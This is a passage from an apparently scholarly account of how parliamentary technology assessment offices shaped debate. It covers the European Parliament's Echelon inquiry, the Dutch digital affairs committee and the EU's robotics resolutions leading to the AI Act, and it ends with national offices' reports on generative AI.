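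The Parliament still supported some interception despite concern about Echelon. On 7 May 1999, soon after Campbell finished his report, members accepted a Council resolution to help police and security services intercept new kinds of communication, according to FECL's *Interception Capabilities 2000* (1999).

### The temporary committee

Campbell presented his findings to the civil liberties committee in February 2000. Its chairman, Graham Watson, invited companies that had been victims of espionage to come forward, because the STOA study did not give enough detail. In a plenary debate on 30 March, a commissioner read out assurances from London and Washington without naming Echelon, and most of the members who spoke found this inadequate.

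The Greens wanted a committee of inquiry and collected 170 signatures, 13 more than they needed. The leaders of the political groups refused, and on 5 July the Parliament set up a temporary committee instead. It had 36 members, a year to report and no power to demand documents. Schmid, its rapporteur, defended the choice by arguing that a committee of inquiry could examine only breaches of European Community law, which did not cover security policy or the conduct of countries outside the EU. He added that governments could have withheld secret documents from it anyway. Piodi and Mombelli accept this reasoning but suspect that the largest groups, to which almost all the British members belonged, also wanted to avoid accusing Britain.

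The committee heard journalists, lawyers, encryption experts and officials. Campbell told the committee that American intelligence reached companies through the Advocacy Center, an office of the US Department of Commerce that helps exporters win contracts. James Bamford, an American writer on the NSA, disagreed. He had found no evidence in 20 years that the agency passed intelligence to firms, and thought the violation of privacy was a much bigger problem for Europe.

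Officials were less forthcoming. António Vitorino, the commissioner for justice, joked, "I believe in God and in Echelon, but I have never met either." Only four national parliaments sent representatives to a hearing in November 2000. When a delegation travelled to Washington in May 2001, the NSA, the CIA, the State Department and the Advocacy Center cancelled their meetings.

### What the committee confirmed and rejected

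The committee adopted Schmid's report on 3 July 2001 by 27 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions.

| Claim in the STOA studies | The committee's finding |
|---|---|
| The UKUSA countries run a global interception network | Confirmed |
| Its targets are mainly non-military | Confirmed: it intercepts private and commercial communications |
| It intercepts all email, telephone and fax messages in Europe | Rejected |
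| It serves to win contracts for American firms | Interception of companies confirmed, but no proven case of help to their competitors |

*Echelon interception system*, the European Parliament's official summary of the report, acknowledged that there was no formal proof that the network existed. Schmid had to rely on clues. Intercepting satellite traffic worldwide requires large antennas in several regions, and he identified suitable stations from their size, type and restricted access. Declassified American documents mentioned Echelon by name, and former intelligence staff and several governments had confirmed parts of the story. He concluded that the network's existence was "no longer in doubt".

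Wright's claim of total surveillance was wrong because satellites carried so little of the traffic. Telecommunications companies told the committee that satellites carried between 0.4 and 5 per cent of international communications in central Europe. Cables carried most of the rest, and Schmid thought the UKUSA countries could tap European cables at an acceptable cost only on British territory. For comparison, he cited figures for Germany's foreign intelligence service in 2000. Some 800,000 of the roughly 10 million daily international communications to and from Germany went by satellite, and the service's computers searched about 75,000 of those, less than 1 per cent of the total. Computers also could not yet reliably recognise spoken words regardless of who was speaking. By then Campbell had also written that the early belief in total monitoring was mistaken.

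The evidence on industrial espionage was confused. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, had said publicly that the United States spied in Europe to detect bribery but did not pass what it learned to American companies. Schmid compared published accounts of alleged cases and found that they contradicted each other. Reports about the German wind turbine maker Enercon, for example, variously blamed the NSA, the Department of Commerce and a rival company that had photographed the equipment. He said Campbell's explanation of the Advocacy Center's success was speculation. But the committee couldn't check the American denials either, because the Center had refused to meet the delegation.

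This gap in the evidence weakened the Parliament's legal position. On Schmid's reading, a network used purely for state security did not violate EU law, which did not cover such activity. A member state that helped a foreign service steal business secrets would violate it, but nobody had substantiated that allegation. Another argument was that permanent and random interception would violate the European Convention on Human Rights, because it would be out of proportion to any security purpose. But the Convention was not EU law, and the United States had not signed it.

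### The resolution and the attacks of 11 September

On 5 September 2001 the Parliament adopted the resolution by 367 votes to 159, with 34 abstentions, though the entry in its own database, *Echelon interception system* (2001), records 154 votes against. The Parliament asked Britain and Germany to allow American interception from their territory only if it complied with the Convention. It also called for proper parliamentary supervision of intelligence services in every member state and an agreement with the United States on privacy. The resolution promoted encryption and open-source software, whose published code lets users check for hidden access.

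The Parliament left out one recommendation from Schmid's report, that the British authorities explain their role in the alliance. It also asked member states to pool their own interception resources, which Agence Europe reported under the title *Parliament calls for a European surveillance system to be set up* (2001). The Greens thought the report focused too much on companies and too little on ordinary people's privacy.

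The inquiry changed what the Commission was prepared to say. In 1998 it told members that nobody had given it evidence of the system. In the debate of September 2001, it said that the references Schmid had collected "build up a body of evidence" (European Commission, 2001).

The attacks on New York and Washington came six days after the vote, and governments wanted more surveillance. The resolution was not binding, and the Council and Commission did not report back on it until October 2002. Both pointed to a directive of July 2002 on privacy in electronic communications, which required member states to protect the confidentiality of messages. This was not much of a response to Echelon, since the directive replaced one from 1997 on the same subject and state security remained outside EU law. Patricia McKenna, a Green, objected that the directive also allowed member states to make companies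 retain data about their customers for a limited time.

Carlos Coelho, who had chaired the temporary committee, said the report seemed to have been forgotten. On 7 November 2002 the Parliament passed another resolution, regretting that the Council and Commission had failed to respond adequately. In the same resolution, it asked for closer cooperation between European intelligence services against terrorism.

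### STOA's return to the subject after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that British and American agencies were collecting communications on a huge scale, including from fibre-optic cables. Schmid's estimate of their reach now looked too low, at least for the newer technology.

In early 2015, STOA published *Mass surveillance of IT users*, a two-part study. One part covered the risks of existing networks and services, and the other covered longer-term ways to improve security and privacy. STOA calls the study "very popular" in a description carried by EPTA, but does not name any law that it influenced. The most obvious candidate would be the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, but the study came too late to shape the Commission's proposal in 2012 or the Parliament's backing of the reform in March 2014. It could have helped members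 in the final negotiations, but there is no evidence that it did. The regulation also exempts national security, so it does not govern the interception that Snowden had exposed.

### Setting an agenda without changing the law

An assessment office can set a legislature's agenda by getting members to spend time on a question they would otherwise have left alone, or it can change the law by altering the content of a binding text. The Echelon studies set the agenda about as clearly as an assessment office can. The connection is explicit in the temporary committee's mandate, which named the 1999 STOA report and required members to verify the system it described. Schmid also credited STOA with prompting debates in the parliaments of almost every member state. The French and Belgian parliaments followed with their own reports on Echelon, and the Belgian report revealed that the country's intelligence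 services had learned of the network only from public documents.

STOA deserves only part of the credit, because Hager and Campbell had done most of the investigating as journalists, and campaigners spread the text. Piodi and Mombelli add that trade disputes had already strained relations with the United States, which probably made members more receptive.

The studies are not known to have changed any law, and the Parliament's limited powers explain much of this. The Parliament could not propose legislation, and the governments it wanted to restrain ran the intelligence services. By contrast, when STOA reported on breast implants during the Echelon debate, the Commission could respond to the Parliament's resolution with a directive because the EU already regulated medical devices. The attacks of September 2001 made action on Echelon less likely, but the response had already been weak for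 more than three years.

It is harder to tell whether the affair damaged STOA's reputation for caution. Schmid remarked in a footnote that STOA's documents were "not subject to scientific review", a serious criticism of an office meant to give reliable advice. The Parliament had needed a year-long inquiry to separate fact from exaggeration in the studies. Yet the civil liberties committee had asked STOA for more work after the first study, and the members of STOA's panel still regarded the office as a credible source in 2014, though they were not neutral.

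The exaggeration did more visible harm to the debate. In September 1998 the commissioner Martin Bangemann told the Parliament that nobody had shown the system existed "in the form suggested". Because Wright had suggested that it intercepted everything, Bangemann could say this truthfully without discussing what the network really did. A more careful study would have been harder to dismiss, but it might also have attracted far less press attention.

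## The Netherlands: how a report on digital technology changed parliament's own committees

In 2017 the Rathenau Institute urged both houses of the Dutch parliament to debate digital technology more coherently. It later did research for the members who designed a standing committee on digital affairs, which the House of Representatives, the Tweede Kamer, created in 2021. A parliament controls its own committees, so it can act on advice about them without asking a minister. The European Parliament could do little about Echelon, by contrast, because national governments ran the intelligence services.

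### How the Rathenau Institute works

The institute is state-funded but sets its own work programme. It does not have to wait for a committee's request, as TAB does, and it can speak to the press without parliament's approval. According to Ganzevles and van Est, it began with research, moved in the 1990s to "interactive" assessment, which brings the interested parties together, and moved again in 1999 to "communicative" assessment, which aims at wider public debate.

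Its project on the trade in human body materials is an example of the later method. The institute told EPTA that the subject kept coming up on late-night talk shows and that parliament held a round table on it. A documentary from the project, "Baby for Sale", led the cabinet to adopt an official position.

The Rathenau Institute also approaches members directly, often writing to them just before a debate. After the election of November 2023, it offered new members of the digital affairs committee an introduction tailored to their needs, in its *Kennismaking Commissie Digitale Zaken* (2023). Public funding does not seem to stop the institute from criticising the government. In its *Reactie op de NDS* (2025), it told parliament that the government's new digital strategy ignored problems such as the trade in personal data, and that this reflected a narrow view of the government's role.

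The Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, has no research service of its own for technology. *Update vereist* ("Update Required"), the 2020 report of its temporary committee on the digital future, contrasted this with Britain, Germany and the United States.

### The Senate's question and the institute's answer

In September 2014, about a year after Snowden's disclosures, six senators from six parties asked the government to have the Rathenau Institute study whether the country needed a committee to advise on the ethical side of digital technology. Their motion, *Motie van het lid Gerkens c.s* (Gerkens, Franken and colleagues, 2014), followed a debate on privacy and the intelligence services in the upper house, the Senate (Eerste Kamer). The Senate reports that it adopted the motion on 7 October, with only the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) against.

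The motion named the institute, so this link is certain. But the senators were concerned before the institute gave its advice, and in March 2014 they had passed a motion on ethical questions in technology and innovation policy.

The institute published its report, *Opwaarderen* ("Urgent Upgrade"), on 9 February 2017. The interior ministry confirmed to the Senate that day that the work followed from the motion (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2017). The report went well beyond the original question. According to a later summary by the Rathenau Institute (2018), it found that digital technology was putting privacy, safety, equal treatment and personal autonomy under pressure. A law and a regulator protected privacy, but oversight of the other values was much weaker. For example, software that predicts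 whether a suspect will offend again can discriminate without anybody noticing.

The institute wanted the cabinet to adopt a single vision of digital technology and public values, and it proposed a national dialogue, as the trade magazine Computable reported. In a message to parliament, the Rathenau Institute (2018) also recommended regular debates across committee boundaries in both houses, but not a new standing committee. Members could use these debates to check whether public values were getting better protection.

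The government considered *Opwaarderen* together with another of the institute's reports, on human rights and robots. In 2018 it introduced an umbrella digital agenda, with separate agendas for cybersecurity and data, and the ministers responsible began to meet every two weeks. These steps resemble the single vision that the institute had wanted, but the temporary committee's account does not mention the institute, so the connection is an inference. The government was less receptive when a member of the House asked it to look for gaps in the supervision of algorithms, replying that a separate regulator was unnecessary.

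### The temporary committee of 2019

In February 2019 the House's governing board asked four members to work out what a committee on digital technology might cover. In *Parlementair Onderzoek Digitale Toekomst*, Buitenweg, van Dam and colleagues (2019) complained that the House knew too little and was "in a certain sense powerless". They proposed a temporary committee to find a remedy.

The four members' proposal cited the Senate's 2014 motion but not *Opwaarderen*, and it credited the Senate with the study that the institute had carried out. The members named several other influences, including advice from the Council of State on digital technology and the rule of law, and a Utrecht University study of algorithms and fundamental rights. They had also heard companies and scientists ask parliament for more direction, and they admired what the German and Finnish parliaments were doing. *Opwaarderen*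 was therefore at most one of several reasons for the proposal. The House had voted unanimously in June for a motion asking for such a committee, and set it up on 2 July 2019.

The new committee had seven members from seven parties, including all four who had written the proposal. Martin Bosma of the PVV, who sat on the governing board, later mocked the inquiry as a long build-up to a conclusion its members had lobbied for in advance. His criticism had some basis, because the discussion had started with the idea of a specialist committee. Kathalijne Buitenweg, the Green who chaired the temporary committee, replied that its members had known they wanted to bring knowledge together but had taken a long time to decide how to do so within the House's structure.

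The temporary committee commissioned three studies. Radboud University analysed ten years of parliamentary debates, Utrecht University examined three cases, and the Rathenau Institute compared the House with other parliaments. The argument that the House needed to change relied largely on the first two studies. Utrecht found, for instance, that members had argued about how long the police could keep records from number-plate cameras, but not about whether the technology was desirable.

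The committee's best example was three letters on AI that three members of the government sent the House on 8 October 2019. One contained a plan of action, the second discussed public values and human rights, and the third covered safeguards for data analysis by public bodies. The cabinet had coordinated the letters, but the House sent them to three committees. Mostly different members dealt with each letter, and nobody had the task of considering all three together.

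### What the House learned from other parliaments

The institute had more influence on the remedy. It first used documents to study ten countries, then examined five parliaments more closely through interviews and visits.

| Parliament | Arrangement | What the temporary committee took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Standing committee on the digital agenda | It dealt with four of the 14 ministries, and other committees more often led on important bills |
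| United Kingdom | Committee inquiries and a sub-committee on disinformation | Inquiries gave members a better grip on the subject, though their topics sometimes overlapped |
| United States | Hearings and a large support staff | Hearings were much less thorough than British inquiries |
| Norway | Technology group led by six members from five parties | It held five informal meetings a year for any interested member |
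| Denmark | Working group on the UN's development goals | It advised other committees and helped them to set their agendas |

The German example affected the design of the Dutch committee. The House's interior committee asked whether the same weakness could arise in the Netherlands. The temporary committee replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2020) that the new committee would have the same status as any other and would deal mainly with one minister. If several ministers shared responsibility for digital policy, the House would choose which of them the committee dealt with. Buitenweg later said in debate that she and her colleagues had looked at the German committee and disliked its lack of power.

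This is the best-documented part of the institute's influence, because the record contains both the finding and the members' use of it. The evidence that *Opwaarderen* had influence is weaker, little more than an entry in the temporary committee's bibliography. The diagnosis of fragmented debate also matches the institute's earlier advice, but by 2020 the members had evidence for it from Radboud, Utrecht and their own experience.

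The House would probably have created a committee even without the institute, because influential members already wanted one, but it might have copied the German model more closely. The institute also stood to gain from a specialist committee, which would give it a regular audience and perhaps commissioned work.

### The benefits scandal and the decision of 2020

The House debated the proposal on 30 September 2020, as recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Meer parlementaire grip op digitalisering*. Members of five parties moved that the House accept the recommendations and set up the standing committee after the next election.

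The plan for the new committee did not originate in the childcare benefits scandal, though the scandal may have made members elected in March 2021 more willing to carry it out. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and made them repay large sums, and its risk-scoring system had treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The 2019 proposal did not mention the affair, and nobody raised it in the September debate. The plan already existed when a parliamentary inquiry reported on the scandal in December 2020 and the government resigned in January 2021.

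Members talked much more about the coronavirus contact-tracing app. The health committee had led the work on it and suddenly had to judge how Bluetooth worked and whether Apple and Google were gaining an infrastructure for surveillance. Buitenweg said hardly anyone in the House knew enough to answer these questions, and members of other committees had rushed in to help.

In the debate, Buitenweg cited a Rathenau Institute report from that week as evidence of gaps in the legal framework. Bosma ridiculed the institute for counting how often members had used the word "digitalisation", but Radboud University had done the counting.

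### What the standing committee has done

The standing committee started work within weeks of the 2021 election. According to Computable, its aims were to keep an overview of digital developments and their effects on jobs, security, democracy and privacy, and to connect the House's work on these developments.

The committee has made some progress on the second aim. The Tweede Kamer's *Besluitenlijst van de procedurevergadering van woensdag 21 januari 2026* (2026), a list of decisions from one of its meetings, shows it leading on the agenda while seven other committees followed particular items, five of them the same one. In 2019 no single committee had this role for the three letters on AI. The list shows only how the House distributes its work, and a committee that follows an item may pay it little attention.

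The committee has also commissioned research, as the temporary committee had hoped. It asked the Rathenau Institute to study online tracking, which means recording what people do on websites and apps, often to show them personalised content. The committee published the study in July 2025, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken* (2025). Working for the committee gives the institute a direct route to the members concerned, which it did not have in 2017, but no change in the law is known to have come from the study.

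The committee's effect on European law, which matters most in this field, is harder to establish. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in April 2021, when the committee was just starting. The House could influence the text mainly by pressing the Dutch government to take a position in negotiations with other member states. This is why the temporary committee had wanted its successor to learn of EU proposals early. No provision of the Act is known to have come from the standing committee's work, but a national committee's influence on such a negotiation would be hard to detect.

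There are also signs of continuing weakness. Only four members, including the chair, took part when the committee debated digital government in 2023 (Tweede Kamer, 2023). One poorly attended meeting proves little, but the temporary committee had complained that often only a handful of members worked on digital issues. Before a debate in April 2026, the Rathenau Institute's *Digitale infrastructuur en autonomie* (2026) warned that there was still no adequate overview of how far the Dutch government depended on large technology companies. Company takeovers and new plans to switch suppliers regularly surprised the House.

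There is no known independent evaluation of the committee, and the House did not set a standard that would make one easy. In the 2020 debate, the liberal member Sienot asked how anyone would know whether the committee had had a successful year. Neither of the temporary committee's speakers answered him.

### Do other committees now neglect technology?

A specialist committee may give other members of parliament an excuse to stop thinking about its subject. Van der Molen, a Christian Democrat who supported the plan, asked in 2020 how the House would stop members outside the committee from behaving as if they had outsourced digital technology to it.

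Buitenweg answered that the health committee would still have handled the contact-tracing app, but could have drawn on colleagues who already understood Bluetooth. She said the specialist committee's staff would also help other committees, and she expected more members to take an interest once they saw digital technology as a matter of political choice.

Germany's experience gives some support to both Buitenweg and Van der Molen. Members of the Bundestag's digital committee passed on what they learned to their party groups and wrote instructions for colleagues, as Buitenweg hoped Dutch members would. But they also stood in for those colleagues in debates on digital policy, which is close to what Van der Molen feared.

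Bosma objected that committees would fight over subjects and nobody would settle the disputes. The health effects of 5G, for example, could belong to the health committee or the digital one. Kees Verhoeven, the temporary committee's vice-chair, admitted that there was no clear dividing line, but said committees already had such disputes over European policy. The interior committee had also asked whether every broad theme, such as discrimination or privacy, would now need its own committee. The temporary committee compared digital technology with finance and European affairs, which concern every committee but still have their own.

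The standing committee has since tried to involve the rest of the House. It appointed two of its members as rapporteurs on the digital rule of law and published their final report in July 2025, announcing it in another Tweede Kamer letter, also titled *Brief van de vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken* (2025). The report came with a "digital test", a guide to help members of every committee examine how a bill will work once public bodies carry it out with computers. Four years after the committee began, its members evidently thought their colleagues still needed this help. The guide suggests that creating the committee had not been enough to end the neglect, but it is not evidence that specialisation caused the neglect, which is older than the committee.

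## Artificial intelligence: from the European Parliament's robot study to the generative AI reports

In January 2015, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots and AI. It also asked STOA for a study to support the group. STOA's earlier study of nanotechnology had reached almost nobody in the Parliament, but this time members were already preparing a text in which they could use the results.

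Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, chaired the group, which included members from the industry, internal market and employment committees. It met ten times between May 2015 and September 2016 and took advice from scientists, lawyers and interest groups, according to *New laws needed for robots* (Mańko, 2017). It aimed to ask the European Commission to propose a law, because the Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself. The Commission may refuse but must give reasons (EU Reporter, 2017).

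### STOA's study of machines that act in the world

STOA published *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems* in June 2016. Cyber-physical systems are networks of computers, robots and AI that interact with the physical world, such as self-driving cars, drones and machines that help care for patients. The study used foresight, a method that explores several possible futures instead of predicting one.

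*How will robots change our lives?* (Van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016) describes the three stages of STOA's robot study. Technical experts first reviewed trends in seven fields, including healthcare, farming, energy and transport. Engineers and social scientists then wrote scenarios for the years up to 2050 to find out what might worry people. In the last stage, "legal backcasting", the researchers worked back from these scenarios to identify laws that might need to change.

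The general conclusions were that connected machines would raise questions about liability, privacy and data ownership, and that safety rules would need updating for robots that work close to people. STOA's accompanying briefing was more practical, listing the likely issues, the committees concerned and the laws that might need review for each of seven policy areas, according to European Sources Online.

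In *CPS for community security and safety*, a chapter of the study, Henshaw and van Barneveld (2016) acknowledged that the method was limited because not every effect of these machines translates easily into law. People often disagree about whether an effect is harmful, who is responsible for it, and whether the state should intervene.

### What passed into the 2017 resolution

Delvaux had published her proposals on 31 May 2016, a month before STOA released the study. The European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) already contained her most controversial idea, a legal status for robots, so the idea did not come from the published study. She might have seen unfinished work on the study, since STOA was carrying it out for her own group.

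STOA's staff did contribute to one part of the draft, the "Charter on Robotics" in its annex, which contained a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. Designers were to build in kill switches and make robots recognisable as robots, and users were not to turn robots into weapons. The full Parliament adopted its resolution on 16 February 2017 and stated in it that STOA's foresight unit had helped to draw up the charter (the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017)). Assessment offices can rarely point to a passage in a parliamentary text that they helped to write. But the charter was voluntary, and the resolution could only ask the Commission to take account of it.

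The wording of the two texts also shows traces of STOA's work. Delvaux's draft mentioned the "soft impacts" of robots on human dignity, in quotation marks, and STOA's researchers used the same term for the effects they examined in their second stage. The draft did not mention cyber-physical systems, but the resolution asked for an EU definition of them and referred to them in passages on data protection, energy networks, and devices in the human body that a hacker could switch off. Van Woensel and colleagues had suggested that committees use the study to prepare their opinions on the draft, and six committees gave opinions, so the term may have reached the resolution through them. It may also have come from engineers and Commission officials, who were using it too.

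The study was the only expert work that the resolution cited in its preamble, but the National Law Review reported that the resolution was based on a series of reports from Robolaw, a research project on law and robotics.

Members changed much of Delvaux's draft before the final vote, and mostly made it more cautious.

| Subject | Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
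| Legal status | Electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations" | Electronic persons responsible for making good any damage, and only "in the long run" |
| Compensation fund | Could also hold investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services | No mention of investments, donations or payments |
| Liability | Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, as the general rule | The Commission to study whether strict liability or another approach is better |
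| EU agency for robotics and AI | To be created | The Commission to consider it |
| Work and welfare | A general basic income to be "seriously considered" | The Commission to study different scenarios for social security |

The Parliament adopted the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to EU Reporter. However, the Parliament's own summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the result as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

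### The dispute over electronic persons

The idea of an electronic person addressed a legal problem. If a robot injures somebody, the victim can normally claim against the manufacturer for a defect or against the user for a mistake. Delvaux and her colleagues worried that a robot that learns from experience might cause harm that no human had programmed or could have foreseen. The victim might then be unable to show who was responsible. A company is a legal person, so a victim can sue it without finding out which employee was at fault. An electronic person with its own fund could pay damages in a similar way.

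The legal affairs committee commissioned a second study to examine the draft, this time from the Parliament's policy department rather than STOA. The French lawyer Nathalie Nevejans finished it in October 2016, four months before the vote. The study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), supported much of the draft but called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate".

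Her main argument was that a company can act in law only because human beings act for it. If a human also acted for the electronic person, the new status would be a complicated way of holding that human responsible. Otherwise, a machine with no will of its own would have to take part in legal life by itself. She argued that compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, both already proposed in the draft, would protect victims better. She also warned that if robots had rights, a robot might refuse to enter a dangerous area, or a care robot might demand a salary before looking after an elderly person.

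Parliament partly followed her advice. Members removed the words about rights and a remark she had criticised, that robots might one day become self-aware. They added that for the time being "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". But they kept other things she had objected to, including the term "smart robot", a reference to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and, most importantly, the electronic person as one of six options for the Commission to examine. Other members and lobbyists may have asked for the same changes, and the resolution did not cite her study, so how much she influenced them is uncertain.

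According to the RENFORCE Blog (2018), Nevejans then took her case to the Commission in an open letter in March 2018, while the Commission was preparing its first strategy on AI. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reported in April that more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed the letter. They thought the plan rested on a view of robots distorted by science fiction and sensational announcements.

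Delvaux replied that the Parliament had never meant to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to look into the legal consequences, according to Agence Europe. She was right about the text, which asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the options. But her critics' objection still applied after the word "rights" was deleted, because a robot that has to pay for the damage it causes needs money of its own, and so would need at least a right to hold property.

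The Commission did not take up the proposal. Its response of May 2017 addressed product liability, product safety, insurance for autonomous cars and research funding, the National Law Review reported. At the launch of the AI strategy on 25 April 2018, a journalist asked the commissioner Andrus Ansip whether robots would have human rights. Ansip answered that he did not think the robot vacuum cleaner then cleaning his flat needed them (Embling, *I won't be replaced by robot vacuum cleaner, quips EU commissioner*, 2018).

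The Parliament dropped the idea in October 2020. Its new resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), said it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Members reasoned that harm from AI nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with a system. If nobody can trace a particular error, the law can still make the people who created or controlled the risk liable, as it does with car owners. This was close to what Nevejans had advised four years earlier, and this time the resolution cited her study. The Commission had never shown any interest in legal personality for AI.

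### The Parliament prepares for an AI law

The liability resolution was one of three on AI that the Parliament passed on 20 October 2020. The others dealt with ethics and intellectual property, according to *EP's Resolutions on Ethical Framework, Civil Liability and Intellectual Property Rights*. Members wanted binding rules in all EU countries and set out what those rules should contain.

The Parliament proposed listing every high-risk kind of AI in an annex, which the Commission would review at least every six months. Operators of those systems would be strictly liable, while operators of other systems would generally be liable only if they were at fault. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, also has an annex of high-risk uses. This similarity is weak evidence that the Commission copied the Parliament, because the Commission had already suggested regulating AI by level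 of risk in its white paper of February 2020.

The seven pieces of expert work that members cited in the 2020 preamble give some idea of where they were getting their expertise. Three came from the Parliament's own services: STOA's 2016 briefing, Nevejans's study and an economic assessment by the research service. The other four came from two expert groups appointed by the Commission, the institution that would draft the law. In 2017, STOA had been the only expert source.

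STOA had meanwhile published a good deal on AI. Its *AI Repository* (2021) listed the studies, blog posts, videos and events that STOA and the research service had produced, from work on the economics of AI in road transport to a short note, "What if AI took care of traffic as well as driving?" The European Science-Media Hub's *STOA's key work on artificial intelligence in the European Parliament's legislative term* (2024) said that STOA's work had been "feeding the discussions" on the AI Act. STOA oversees the Hub, so this is the office's own account of its influence, and no clause of the Act is known to have come from a STOA study.

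The Parliament also created a special committee on AI, as the Dutch House had done with its temporary committee on digital technology. Niestadt (2022), of the research service, explained that members decided in June 2020 to set it up to investigate problems such as discrimination and opaque decisions, as well as AI's effects on the economy. It started work in September 2020. It also had to compare how countries outside the EU were dealing with AI (Pingen, 2022, *AIDA Adopts Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*).

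The Commission proposed the AI Act seven months after the committee's first meeting, before the committee had adopted its own report on 22 March 2022. The European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022) contained a proposed resolution of nearly sixty pages; its rapporteur was the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss. According to ActuIA, the full Parliament approved the recommendations by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The German liberal Svenja Hahn, who had coordinated her group's work on the committee, said it was now "crucial to implement the main takeaways" in the AI Act (ALDE Party, 2022).

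The resolution was long enough to include something for nearly everyone in Parliament, which may help explain why so few members voted against it. The committee probably had more influence through its members than through the resolution. Dragoș Tudorache, the Romanian liberal who had chaired the committee, became one of the two lead rapporteurs on the AI Act, and Voss and Hahn negotiated the text for their political groups. They had already spent eighteen months hearing witnesses on AI, an advantage similar to the one Alain Claeys had when France revised its bioethics law.

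### General-purpose models and the question of who understood them

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its intended purpose. The provider of a system for sorting job applications would have strict duties, and the provider of a spam filter would have hardly any. This works badly for a general-purpose model, which one company trains and thousands of others use for purposes it may never have considered. A recruitment firm could build its software on such a model and be responsible for a system whose training data it had never seen.

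The national governments addressed general-purpose AI systems before the Parliament did. On 6 December 2022, the Council adopted a negotiating position that applied some of the high-risk duties to these systems but left the details for the Commission to settle later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, but that was not the reason for the provision, which Council officials had been drafting for months.

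ChatGPT had more effect on the Parliament, which was still preparing its position. In April 2023 twelve members working on the Act, including Tudorache, published a letter promising rules designed for very powerful AI. On 14 June the Parliament voted to make developers of "foundation models" assess and reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and register them. Developers of generative AI would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used for training.

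In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for the models themselves. The Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding rules, and the final law of 2024 has two levels of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must provide technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to carry such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties have applied since August 2025.

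Members needed technical help with all of this, and several groups were eager to provide it. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, published a brief, signed by more than fifty experts and organisations, that argued against exempting general-purpose AI from the Act. Companies had been making their case to officials for longer. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. The Parliament's position was closer to what AI Now's signatories wanted, though members also had their own political reasons to act after ChatGPT became famous.

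Members' assistants and the political groups' advisers did much of the detailed drafting, and they had only weeks to decide which parts of this advice to believe. STOA's contractor studies were too slow for that and better suited to questions that members could foresee. Most likely, members' staff drew on academics, campaigners, companies and the Commission, and STOA supplied at most some of the background. This is an inference from the timing and from who was publicly active, and the private meetings that would test it are hard to trace.

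In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. It postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in The National Law Review. Members had been preparing for the high-risk duties since the robot study of 2016, longer than for any other part of the law, but these duties will now apply more than two years after the rules on general-purpose models, which members added in the last year of negotiations.

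### How the national offices responded to generative AI

The Bundestag's research committee asked TAB for a study of ChatGPT, and TAB published it in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The committee discussed the subject with experts in public the same month. TAB finished much faster than usual by writing a background paper that mostly reviewed existing knowledge, without commissioning outside expert reports.

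The members of EPTA also produced a joint report on generative AI, which appeared "just in time" for the network's annual conference in Barcelona in autumn 2023. It compared how different parliaments saw the technology, which no single office could have done as easily. Negotiators did not agree on the final rules of the AI Act until December, so a national parliament could still have used the report to question its government about them, but no case of this is known.

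OPECST's report followed in November 2024, at the request of the governing boards of both houses. One deputy and two senators wrote it, in keeping with the office's tradition, and some of their proposals concerned the international AI summit that Paris hosted the following February. The EU had already adopted the AI Act, so the report could influence how France applied the law or what France argued for abroad, but not the text of the law.

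In the UK, POST has studied AI one subject at a time. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (2025) covered how British workplaces were using AI and what this meant for jobs and working conditions.

| Work | Published | Time since ChatGPT's release | Who asked for it | Use in parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAB, study of ChatGPT | April 2023 | 5 months | Bundestag's research committee | Public committee session in the same month |
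| EPTA, joint report | Autumn 2023 | About 10 months | The member offices | Conference in Barcelona |
| OPECST, report on AI after ChatGPT | November 2024 | 24 months | Governing boards of both houses | Adopted by the office's members; proposals for the Paris summit |
| POST, AI and employment | December 2025 | 36 months | Subjects normally chosen by POST's officials | None known |

The table suggests that speed depended on the format. TAB's quick paper reached its committee while members were still forming an opinion, while OPECST, where members of parliament write the reports themselves, took almost five times as long. These figures don't measure how hard each office worked, however. OPECST received its request well after ChatGPT's release, and a briefing about employment is more useful once employers have used the technology. POST had also published more general briefings on AI in the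 meantime.

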